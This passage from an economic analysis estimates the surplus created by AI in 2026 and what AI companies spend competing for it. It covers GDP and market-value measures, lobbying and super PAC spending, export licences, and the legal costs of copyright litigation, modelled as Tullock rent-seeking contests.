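Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom in data centres had raised GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Construction and equipment alone raised it by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with them. In an economy of roughly $34 trillion, these effects are worth about $100 billion and $200 billion a year. The effect of construction and equipment is small because American firms import most of the equipment, and imports don't count towards GDP.

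Both figures measure extra demand rather than the value of AI. If a company built a data centre and never switched it on, the construction would still raise GDP. Someone who uses a free chatbot to draft a letter may save an hour without adding anything to GDP. Furman leaves out any productivity gains, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

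Another problem with the broad measure is that it counts some wasteful spending as surplus. If two labs build duplicate data centres only to keep up with each other, their spending goes into the numerator as waste, but the domestic part also raises GDP, which enlarges the denominator and makes the rate look lower. For this reason the GDP effect seems the weakest of the four candidates.

### Market value as a forecast

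A company's market value is roughly what investors think its future profits are worth today. Anthropic began its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, with a market value of $2.01 trillion and ended it at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that time Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion and Microsoft, which has many businesses besides AI, $3.8 trillion. OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

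Almost all of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value depends on forecasts of much higher profits. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, that value corresponds to a profit of $175 billion a year forever, or $88 billion next year growing by 5 percent annually. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was equivalent to about $10 billion a year.

Such forecasts have been badly wrong before. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised* (Nordhaus, 2005) attributes the 1990s bubble in technology shares to the "alchemist fallacy". An alchemist who learns to make gold from lead expects to get rich at today's gold price, forgetting that the price will fall once others learn the trick. Investors were right that the internet would be valuable, but they overestimated how much of the value companies would keep.

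The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters, using a hypothetical $1 billion of annual rent-seeking.

| Denominator | Recent figure | $1 billion as a share | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' surplus | $183 billion a year | 0.5% | Most business use; other countries |
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate | 0.9% | Costs; what users gain beyond the price |
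| Nvidia's profit | $261 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate | 0.4% | Losses elsewhere in the chain |
| Effect on US GDP | $100–200 billion a year | 0.5–1% | Productivity gains; free use |
| Anthropic's market value | $1,750 billion | 0.06% | Users; other companies |

The last share looks tiny partly because market value covers profits in all future years, while the $1 billion covers only one year of spending. A like-for-like comparison would use the present value of future rent-seeking. Users' surplus plus the chain's combined profit comes closest to the definition of the AI surplus, but no available estimate covers both for the same countries and year.

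### How much innovators keep

Nordhaus studied American business from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that producers kept a tiny fraction of the value of their innovations. The figure usually quoted is about 2 percent, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as around 3 percent.

An example shows how the share can be so low. Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $10 in the first year, and then imitation reduces its income by 20 percent a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the innovation is worth $2,000 to society and $40, or 2 percent of that, to the innovator. If faster imitation reduced the income by 80 percent a year, the innovator would keep only 0.6 percent.

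The price of a given AI capability falls quickly, which might suggest that labs will keep even less of the surplus than earlier innovators did. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, roughly 5 percent of its second-quarter total. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively.

But prices can fall without reducing rents. In the earlier example of a coding assistant, the programmer paid $20 a month and cost the supplier $12 to serve. If better software cuts the cost to $6 and the price falls to $14, the supplier still earns $8 a month. Rent moves from suppliers to users only when the price falls by more than the cost. Labs also keep releasing new models, so a lab can earn a fairly steady income from a series of products that each lose their value within months.

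The direct evidence on AI is mixed. In a set of slides, the economist Avinash Collis compared the $97 billion consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue, and calculated that consumers received about 93 percent of the gains. Firms kept less than the other 7 percent, since their costs came out of it. But that ratio is out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion in a single quarter of 2026, although that figure includes revenue from business customers and from other countries.

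Chips don't fit the historical pattern. If Nvidia's current profit of $261 billion a year were 2 percent of the value its chips create, that value would be $13 trillion a year, more than a third of American GDP. Nothing in the productivity evidence suggests an effect near that size. Nvidia probably keeps a much larger share than innovators usually do, and its customers are probably also paying in advance for value that hasn't arrived yet. An innovator's share is also highest at the beginning, starting at 10 percent in the example. So the 2 percent benchmark is more useful for judging how long a lab's profits will last than for estimating anyone's income this year.

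### Why each contest needs its own prize

Suppose a court case will decide whether a lab has to pay for some of its training data. The lab will keep most of its customers whatever the court decides, so its total profit is the wrong prize. The right one, as in the contest models, is how much more winning is worth than losing:

V = (p₁ − p₀) × (π₁/(1 + d) + π₂/(1 + d)² + …)

Here π₁, π₂ and so on are the profits at stake in each year, and d is the discount rate. The chance of earning those profits is p₁ if the contestant wins and p₀ if it loses.

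The profits a firm has at stake in a law depend on how the law affects its rivals. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of three labs $100 million a year. If all three can raise their prices and recover $80 million each, each has $20 million a year at stake. If one lab already complies, the rule adds nothing to its costs and might bring it customers, so it may lobby for the rule.

The two sides in a court case often have very different stakes. A ruling that made a lab pay publishers 2 percent of its revenue would cost the lab about $1.4 billion a year if its annual revenue were $68 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter rate. But a single publisher that brought the case and stood to receive a hundredth of the fees would have only $14 million a year at stake. In a lottery contest with r = 1, the two sides would together spend about 1 percent of what the lab stands to lose. If all the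 publishers sued jointly and shared the costs, the stakes would be equal and predicted spending would rise to 50 percent.

### Working out the value of an export licence

Nvidia assumes no revenue from selling data-centre computing products in China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026. The example below uses illustrative inputs to estimate what an export licence for such sales would be worth.

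Suppose the licence would allow sales of $20 billion a year. Nvidia keeps about 56 percent of its revenue as profit overall, and it might keep 60 percent of these sales, or $12 billion a year, because they would need little extra research. If the profits last three years, until the licence expires or Chinese chips take over the market, they are worth $29.8 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent.

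A licence doesn't guarantee sales, since the Chinese government might discourage companies from buying. Suppose the chance of making the sales is 50 percent with the licence and 10 percent without it, because the rules might be relaxed later anyway. The licence then raises the chance by 40 percentage points, which makes the prize $11.9 billion. This calculation leaves out Nvidia's chance of getting the licence because the contest model already calculates that from what each side spends, and including it here would count it twice.

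| Change to one assumption | Prize, $ billion |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.9 |
| Discount rate of 20 percent | 10.1 |
| Profits last one year | 4.4 |
| Profits last eight years | 25.6 |
| Licence raises the chance of sales by 10 points | 3.0 |
| Licence raises the chance of sales by 70 points | 20.9 |
| Half of the chips would have sold elsewhere for the same profit | 6.0 |

Over three years, the size of the prize depends little on the discount rate and heavily on the other assumptions. If all the unfavourable changes in the table apply at once, the prize is $0.5 billion. With eight years of profits and a 70-percentage-point increase in the chance of sales, it is $45 billion. In a lottery contest between two equal rivals at r = 1, their predicted combined spending would therefore range from about $0.25 billion to $22 billion.

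The last row of the table applies when chips are scarce. A chip sold in China is then one that Nvidia can't sell to someone else, so the licence adds only the difference in profit between the two customers. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of data-centre inputs such as memory chips have risen, which suggests that shortages are a real constraint.

Even so, a rough estimate of the prize is better than a precise figure that measures something else. Using one year of Nvidia's total profit as the prize, for instance, would make predicted spending 22 times as high as in the main example.

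Share prices offer a partial check. Suppose investors think there is a 40 percent chance that Nvidia will get the licence, and its market value rises by $7.2 billion when the government grants it. The share price already included 40 percent of the licence's value, so the rise reflects the other 60 percent, which means investors value the licence at $12 billion. But $7.2 billion is only 0.2 percent of Nvidia's market value, and ordinary daily movements would hide it. The method works better when the decision is a surprise and its effect is large relative to the company's value.

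Estimators should also avoid adding up the prizes from different contests. Suppose a new product would earn a lab 100, but only if the lab wins a copyright case and gets a government licence. Once the lab has won either contest, winning the other is worth 100. Adding the two prizes gives 200, although the product would earn only 100.

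## Counting lobbying and election spending

American law requires companies to disclose much of what they spend on politics, so this part of the narrow measure has the best records. Those records still have large gaps, and press totals based on them often differ.

### What lobbying reports leave out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organisation with its own lobbyists reports every quarter what it spent on influencing Congress and federal agencies. The figure includes payments to outside lobbying firms. Those firms list the same payments as income in their own reports, so adding up every report that names OpenAI counts some money twice.

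Companies report which issues they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. This matters little for Anthropic, but Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and advertising, so counting all of its lobbying as AI lobbying would be a serious overestimate.

Other gaps make the totals too low. Spending on lobbying state governments is reported in separate state registers, if at all. Most federal reports exclude advertising, public relations and grants to think tanks. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client don't have to register, and companies estimate the cost of their own staff's time. Trade associations report their lobbying under their own names, so a company's share of it is hard to trace. In 2013 the political scientist Tim LaPira estimated for the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, that actual spending on lobbying in Washington was about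 twice the disclosed amount.

### Lobbying in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026), a government watchdog's review of disclosures. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier and 23 percent more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts second-quarter spending at $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a total of only $4.4 million.

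The lower figures for the two labs seem correct. Stan reports that their combined spending rose 23 percent from the first quarter, which is consistent with the $2.58 million for that quarter in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Counting outside firms twice could explain why POGO's total is higher, though there may be another cause. If the third-quarter total is too high by the same proportion, the three companies spent about $5.4 million that quarter.

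*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology firm. Stan puts the second-quarter total for seven technology giants, including Meta, Nvidia and Tesla, at $21.25 million. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in the first quarter for 11 companies and their trade associations. The longer list has the smaller total because the two lists contain different companies, so growth rates are only meaningful within one list.

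At these rates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia will spend $19 million to $26 million on lobbying in 2026, and the other six technology giants will spend about $80 million. If a quarter to a half of the giants' lobbying concerns AI, the nine companies together will spend roughly $40 million to $65 million on AI lobbying. Most of that range comes from the share, which is an assumption.

European figures are harder to use. The EU's Transparency Register covers more activities, including public campaigns and position papers, but companies report their annual costs in broad bands. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the register to estimate that the whole digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Applying the same assumed share gives €38 million to €76 million for AI.

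### Election spending

Most AI election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. Headlines usually report what these committees have raised. By June 2026, Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) had counted more than $237 million raised by 17 committees but only $54 million spent. Unspent money hasn't used up any resources, so the narrow measure should include only the $54 million.

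Even the amount raised is uncertain. Leading the Future, the largest network, said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* found $75.8 million in federal filings by Leading the Future's three committees. At least part of the difference is probably money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* adds that companies also give through business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, so the total amount of corporate election money is unknown.

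| Group | Main funders | Aim | Election spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light regulation; one national rulebook | About $37 million on federal races |
| Public First | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards | At least $24 million on federal races |
| Meta's committees | Meta | Friendly state lawmakers, mainly in Texas and California | $1.9 million by June 22 |

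Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit had raised by August (Chenoweth 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), but barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). This restriction may make little difference, because a gift for policy work frees other donors' money for advertising.

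Meta's total is the least certain figure in the table. It comes from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Federal totals leave out state races, so a final total requires state filings. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas alone.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two main networks account for at least $61 million, and smaller groups and late spending by Public First would make up the rest.

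Some of the $79 million is a transfer. If a television station could have sold a slot to a car dealer for $600 and a super PAC pays $1,000, the extra $400 is a rent for the station. The production costs and the displaced advertisement are the real loss. Nobody seems to have measured how AI groups' spending divides between transfers and real losses, so the full $79 million is an upper limit on the resources the advertising used.

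The advertisements probably did little to inform voters about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network supported both candidates. The defence that lobbyists give legislators useful information is hard to extend to spending like this.

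### What the money won

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost, according to a news story reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First had lost one of its 11 races. But AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway, so these records are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

The general election went worse. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, based on a tally of the closest races, and that Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. A week earlier, Sledge had found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A donor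 might well choose safe seats to win the gratitude of incumbents, but not to change the composition of Congress.

### The Bores primary as a contest

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his candidacy. Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

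Other totals are higher. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million in support and $8 million against, and WYSU gives more than $29 million for all AI and technology groups. The wider totals include committees outside the two networks, such as one funded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, which spent $3.3 million. Duplicate records may also explain some of the difference. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists a digital advertising purchase of $294,142 six times between June 15 and June 17. These may be separate purchases, or some may be the same purchase repeated in an amended report.

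In the lottery contest with r = 1, each side spends its stake multiplied by both sides' chances of winning, so its stake can be calculated from its spending. If a dollar was equally effective on either side, Bores had a 62 percent chance of winning, and the stakes were $56 million for Public First and $35 million for Leading the Future. But observers expected Lasher to win, and if Bores had only a 25 percent chance, the stakes were $70 million and $44 million.

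Those are large sums for one seat out of 435. Suppose a national law that overrides state AI rules would be worth $10 billion to Leading the Future's donors, and one hostile member would lower its chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. Keeping that member out would then be worth $10 million to them. Even that estimate is too high, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same state law and promised to pursue the same regulation.

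Both sides were probably spending mainly to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First wanted to show that such people can count on support. A threat that makes a hundred legislators slightly more cautious could be worth far more than one seat. The race didn't clearly demonstrate either point, because Bores lost to someone who supported the same law, and WYSU reports that the advertising seems mainly to have raised Bores's profile.

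The simple model also leaves out the other candidates. Lasher received $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. That money affected what the two networks could achieve, but an estimate of AI rent-seeking should exclude it unless Bloomberg gave it because of AI.

### What the companies are fighting over

| Prize | Who wants it | Who opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws | Leading the Future and its donors | Anthropic and Public First, unless strong federal safeguards come with it |
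| Licences or approval before release | Safety groups; some labs | Many start-up investors and developers of open models |
| Permission to export advanced chips | Nvidia | Anthropic and Public First |
| Government contracts | Each lab and cloud company | Its competitors |
| Data-centre permits | Labs and cloud companies | Many local residents |

The federal override of state AI rules has attracted the most election money. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China. The Senate had already removed an override from a bill, which made the next Congress matter more to both sides. Public First opposes an override that would remove state protections without adequate federal replacements, but it doesn't object to federal rules as such.

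Approval rules divide large labs from start-ups. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate that a federal agency license the most capable models. A licence costs a large lab a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a start-up, so a large lab may want the rule partly because it is a barrier to entry.

The Commerce Department uses export controls to decide whether Nvidia may sell its most advanced chips to China. Anthropic supports strict controls on security grounds, but they also limit the computing power of its Chinese competitors.

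The government can also take part of the rent. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. In the earlier example, Nvidia makes $12 billion of profit on $20 billion of annual sales, so the government would receive $5 billion a year. That would reduce Nvidia's annual profit to $7 billion and the prize from $11.9 billion to about $7 billion. The payment is a transfer, and it reduces the incentive to lobby.

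The labs compete directly with one another for government contracts. In 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to Stan, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported lobbying on defence procurement in the second quarter of 2026. The first contracts are small relative to the labs' revenue, but a supplier whose system is already in use has an advantage when larger contracts follow.

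The main opponents of data-centre permits are residents rather than rivals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### Why is there so little money?

If the true cost of federal lobbying is twice the disclosed amount, the nine companies will spend $80 million to $130 million on AI lobbying in 2026. Adding the $79 million from the super PACs gives roughly $160 million to $210 million. This total leaves out Europe, state politics, undisclosed advertising and lobbying by rights holders, but it is still tiny compared with the prizes.

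Nvidia is the clearest example of the gap because it would collect most of the benefit itself. At the second-quarter rate, it spends $5 million a year on federal lobbying, or 0.04 percent of the $11.9 billion the licence was worth in the example. In a lottery contest at r = 1, two equal rivals would each spend about $3 billion. Nvidia spends about a six-hundredth of that, even if all of its lobbying is about exports.

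The Tullock puzzle is why political spending is so small compared with the value of the policies it might influence. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued that campaign giving is mostly consumption. They argued that individuals, who supply most of the money, give because they enjoy taking part or care about the result, much as they give to charity. The paper also reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect.

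The consumption explanation fits AI less well. A few people and companies with a direct interest in the rules supply most of the super PAC money. Andreessen and Horowitz may sincerely believe that light regulation is good for the country, but their firm has billions of dollars invested in technology companies. The 2003 paper also predates the 2010 court rulings that made super PACs possible.

Weak influence explains more of the low spending. If an extra million dollars barely changes a decision, a company has little reason to spend it, however valuable the decision is. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) compared companies that had donated to narrow winners with those that had donated to narrow losers, and found no significant difference in their later share prices. The 2026 results also suggest that money has limited power where voters are hostile to AI.

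Free-riding surely reduces spending on the federal override, which would benefit every AI developer whether or not it contributed. But Nvidia would receive most of the profit from export licences, so free-riding can't explain why it spends so little to win them, and much of the low spending overall remains unexplained.

Access to legislators may be cheap because, if several of them can offer the same help, none can charge much for it. In a 2016 field experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the group identified them as donors.

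A credible threat can cost even less, because it may work without being carried out. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) models an interest group that can threaten to fund a politician's opponent. If the politician gives in, the group spends little or nothing, so the money that changes hands is a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Its published balance may have affected legislators it spent nothing to support or oppose.

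Some spending is hidden or takes another form. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* attributes $42 million of contributions to Trump to AI industry sources, and Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts brought it influence over policy. That may be true, but an administration that already favoured light regulation might have adopted the same policies without the gifts. Even if Nvidia's true spending were ten times what it disclosed, it would still be less than half a percent of the prize.

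### Measured returns to lobbying

Some studies find very high returns to lobbying. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) examined a temporary American tax cut on foreign profits. In their sample, 93 companies spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion, or about $220 for every dollar spent. This average credits lobbying with the whole tax cut. If lobbying raised the chance of the tax cut by one percentage point, the expected return was about $2.20 per dollar.

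Other studies compare organisations that lobby more with those that lobby less. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) found that companies that increased their lobbying paid lower tax rates the following year, a benefit of roughly $6 to $20 per dollar spent on lobbying. De Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) studied universities that lobbied for federal grants. Those represented by a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee gained $11 to $17 per dollar, and those represented by a member of the House Appropriations Committee gained $20 to $36. Universities with neither had no gain distinguishable from zero. High returns therefore seem to depend on having a well-placed ally, which extra spending can't easily secure.

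*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) comes closest to resolving the puzzle. It estimated a model of lobbying on American energy bills and found that spending had a very small effect on whether a bill passed, yet the average return was over 130 percent. The same can easily happen with chips. If Nvidia's $5 million a year raises the chance of an $11.9 billion prize by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain is $11.9 million, a return of 138 percent, though a second $5 million might add almost nothing.

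For AI, the most convincing explanations seem to be that extra spending buys little influence and that access is cheap. Free-riding also seems important for prizes that companies share, such as the override. A law's value therefore poorly predicts what companies will spend on it. Disclosed spending, adjusted for what the reports omit, is a much better starting point.

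## Counting the cost of lawsuits

Court files show what companies are fighting over, and sometimes what one side's lawyers earned, but rarely both sides' legal bills. The best-documented AI case is the class action that Anthropic settled with authors and publishers for $1.5 billion. Nearly all of that money is a transfer, and the case probably used up about $100 million worth of resources.

### What the suits are about

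| What the suit contests | Example | What the claimant wants |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft | Damages, and control over the use of its articles |
| Trade secrets and staff | xAI against OpenAI | Damages for know-how that former employees allegedly took with them |
| Control of a company | Elon Musk against OpenAI | Money, and limits on OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins |
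| Antitrust | X and xAI against Apple and OpenAI | Damages, and an end to ChatGPT's allegedly exclusive place on the iPhone |
| Patents | Singular Computing against Google | Payment for designs allegedly used in AI chips |
| Harm to users | The parents of Adam Raine against OpenAI | Damages for their son's death, and safeguards for young users |

Training data has produced the most suits. The authors' suit against Anthropic was one of dozens that copyright owners have brought, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). In 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites (AP, 2026). Other courts don't have to follow that ruling. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic told investors that courts had not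 authoritatively settled how copyright applies to training (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, 2026).

Anthropic also faces two suits from music publishers. The first, filed in 2023, covers around 500 works. The publishers expect the second to be among the largest American copyright cases outside class actions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. Film studios including Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025.

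The other groups contain fewer cases, but some claims exceed $1 billion. Musk's lawyers asked in January 2026 for up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. Singular sought $1.67 billion from Google before the two settled in 2024 on undisclosed terms. World IP Review's *Attorneys’ fees slashed as judge signs off landmark $1.5bn Anthropic deal* (2026) includes Apple's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in a list of related stories. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits that families had brought over harm to teenage users.

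Labs sue governments too. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which the company said could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue. A federal court ruled in August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

### Where the $1.5 billion went

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín awarded the authors' lawyers $101.6 million in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). They had first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million. She started from 34,382 hours of work, worth $27.1 million at the lawyers' normal rates, and multiplied that by 3.75 to reward them for the result and for the risk of earning nothing. About a third of those hours were projected future work. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final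 Approval* (2026) calculates that the award comes to about $2,953 an hour.

The $27.1 million of hours counts as waste, and the remaining $74.5 million is a transfer from the authors to their lawyers. Part of the transfer may be a rent, but part pays for hours the same lawyers spend on cases they lose. Lawyers who are paid only when they win break even at a multiplier of 3.75 if they win 27 percent of similar cases. Counting both the hours in the lost cases and the $74.5 million as waste would therefore count some of the same work twice.

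Anthropic's legal costs have to be estimated. It hired major law firms and had to search its own records, but it didn't have to trace hundreds of thousands of rights holders. A range of $20 million to $60 million seems plausible, and the table uses $40 million. The table also assumes that each of the 440,490 claimed works took half an hour of someone's time, at $40 an hour.

| $ million | Paid out | Resources used up |
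|---|---|---|
| Authors' lawyers | 101.6 | 27.1 |
| Experts, discovery and similar expenses | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Reserve, mainly for running the settlement | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Anthropic's legal costs (assumed) | 40 | 40 |
| Claimants' time (assumed) | – | 9 |
| Total | 162 | 97 |

The case therefore cost about 6.5 percent of the settlement amount, or 5 to 8 percent depending on the estimate of Anthropic's costs. Counting the whole fee award would give 11 percent, and counting the whole settlement as waste would overstate the cost by a factor of about fifteen.

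The percentage is low because one case covered 482,460 books. If each book had needed its own suit, at only $10,000 per suit, legal costs would have been $4.8 billion. Most owners would not have sued at all, because the payment is only about $3,127 per claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), and authors often have to split it with their publishers.

Some owners opted out of the settlement, preferring to sue separately. Valid opt-outs covered 1,802 works, which would bring in $5.6 million at the settlement rate but $270 million at the legal maximum of $150,000 per work. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed a group of joined lawsuits.

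The settlement also started a contest over the lawyers' fee. Before retiring, Alsup wrote a memorandum stressing that the court had appointed only two firms to represent the class (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge’s Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025)). Other firms wanted a share anyway and appealed in August 2026. If they succeed, money will move from some lawyers to others, and the hours spent on the appeals will be almost pure rent-seeking.

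### Legal bills in company accounts

Most companies include legal fees in general expenses, but The New York Times reports its spending on generative AI litigation separately. That spending rose to $3.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 3 percent of the company's operating profit of $121.9 million (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*). The newspaper spent $10.8 million in all of 2024.

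Legal reserves are easier to find in accounts than legal fees, but the largest part of a reserve is usually the expected payment to the other side, which is a transfer. Under American accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. Settlement payments can also be made at times that have little to do with when the lawyers did their work. For example, AllMind reports that Anthropic paid $450 million of its settlement in August 2026 and must make the next payment by September 2027.

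The Times figure allows a rough estimate of what all AI disputes cost. At the latest quarterly rate, the newspaper spends about $15 million a year. If OpenAI and Microsoft each spend the same, the dispute costs $45 million a year. If five to ten AI disputes cost that much and another 60 cost $1 million to $3 million each, the total is roughly $300 million to $600 million a year, more than the estimated $160 million to $210 million for lobbying and super PACs in 2026. The number of very expensive disputes is the weakest assumption, since each one adds $45 million.

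### A lawsuit as a contest

In a lottery contest at r = 1 over a stake V, two equal sides that pay their own costs spend V/4 each.

The damages Anthropic faced were very uncertain. At $750 a book, the legal minimum for ordinary infringement, damages for the 482,460 books would have been $362 million. At the maximum of $150,000, they would have been $72 billion. A 2 percent chance of the maximum was enough to make a $1.5 billion settlement worth considering. The authors had good reasons to settle too. Their lawyer, Justin Nelson, told Judge Alsup that they risked receiving nothing at trial and that appeals could take years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*.

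With $1.5 billion at stake, the simple model predicts $750 million in legal costs. The two sides spent around $70 million on litigation, if the estimate for Anthropic is about right. One reason for the gap is that the authors' lawyers decided how much work to put in, and they had agreed to ask for no more than a quarter of the fund, so their stake was at most $375 million against Anthropic's $1.5 billion. With those unequal stakes, the model predicts that the lawyers would spend $60 million and Anthropic $240 million, or $300 million in total.

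That is still more than four times too high. If the stake was $362 million, the same calculation gives $72 million, which is close to the estimate. But the match is not good evidence for the model, because nobody knew what a jury would award and half of the observed figure is assumed. The case also ended before trial, so both sides avoided the most expensive stage.

### When the loser pays

In American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers, although judges can make the loser of a copyright case pay the winner's reasonable fees. In patent cases they can do this only in exceptional circumstances. English courts normally make the loser pay most of the winner's costs.

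Suppose the loser repays a share a of the winner's costs. If the plaintiff spends x and the defendant spends y, the plaintiff wins with probability p = x/(x + y), and its expected gain is

pV − x + a(px − (1 − p)y)

The bracket simplifies to x − y, so the expected gain is

pV − (1 − a)x − ay

The plaintiff now bears only 1 − a of each extra dollar it spends. It keeps spending until Vy/(x + y)² = 1 − a. The defendant faces the same problem, so each side spends V/(4(1 − a)).

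The table gives the result for a stake of 100.

| Share of costs repaid | Each side spends | Total | Plaintiff's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 67 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 200 | −50 |

When the loser repays half of the winner's costs, spending doubles to the full stake. If the loser must repay more than half, a plaintiff who expected the case to reach judgment would not sue. Once the case has begun, though, both sides keep spending, because a side that gives up has to pay part of the other's bill. In practice, courts limit the escalation by refusing to make the loser repay unreasonable costs, and English judges often approve budgets in advance.

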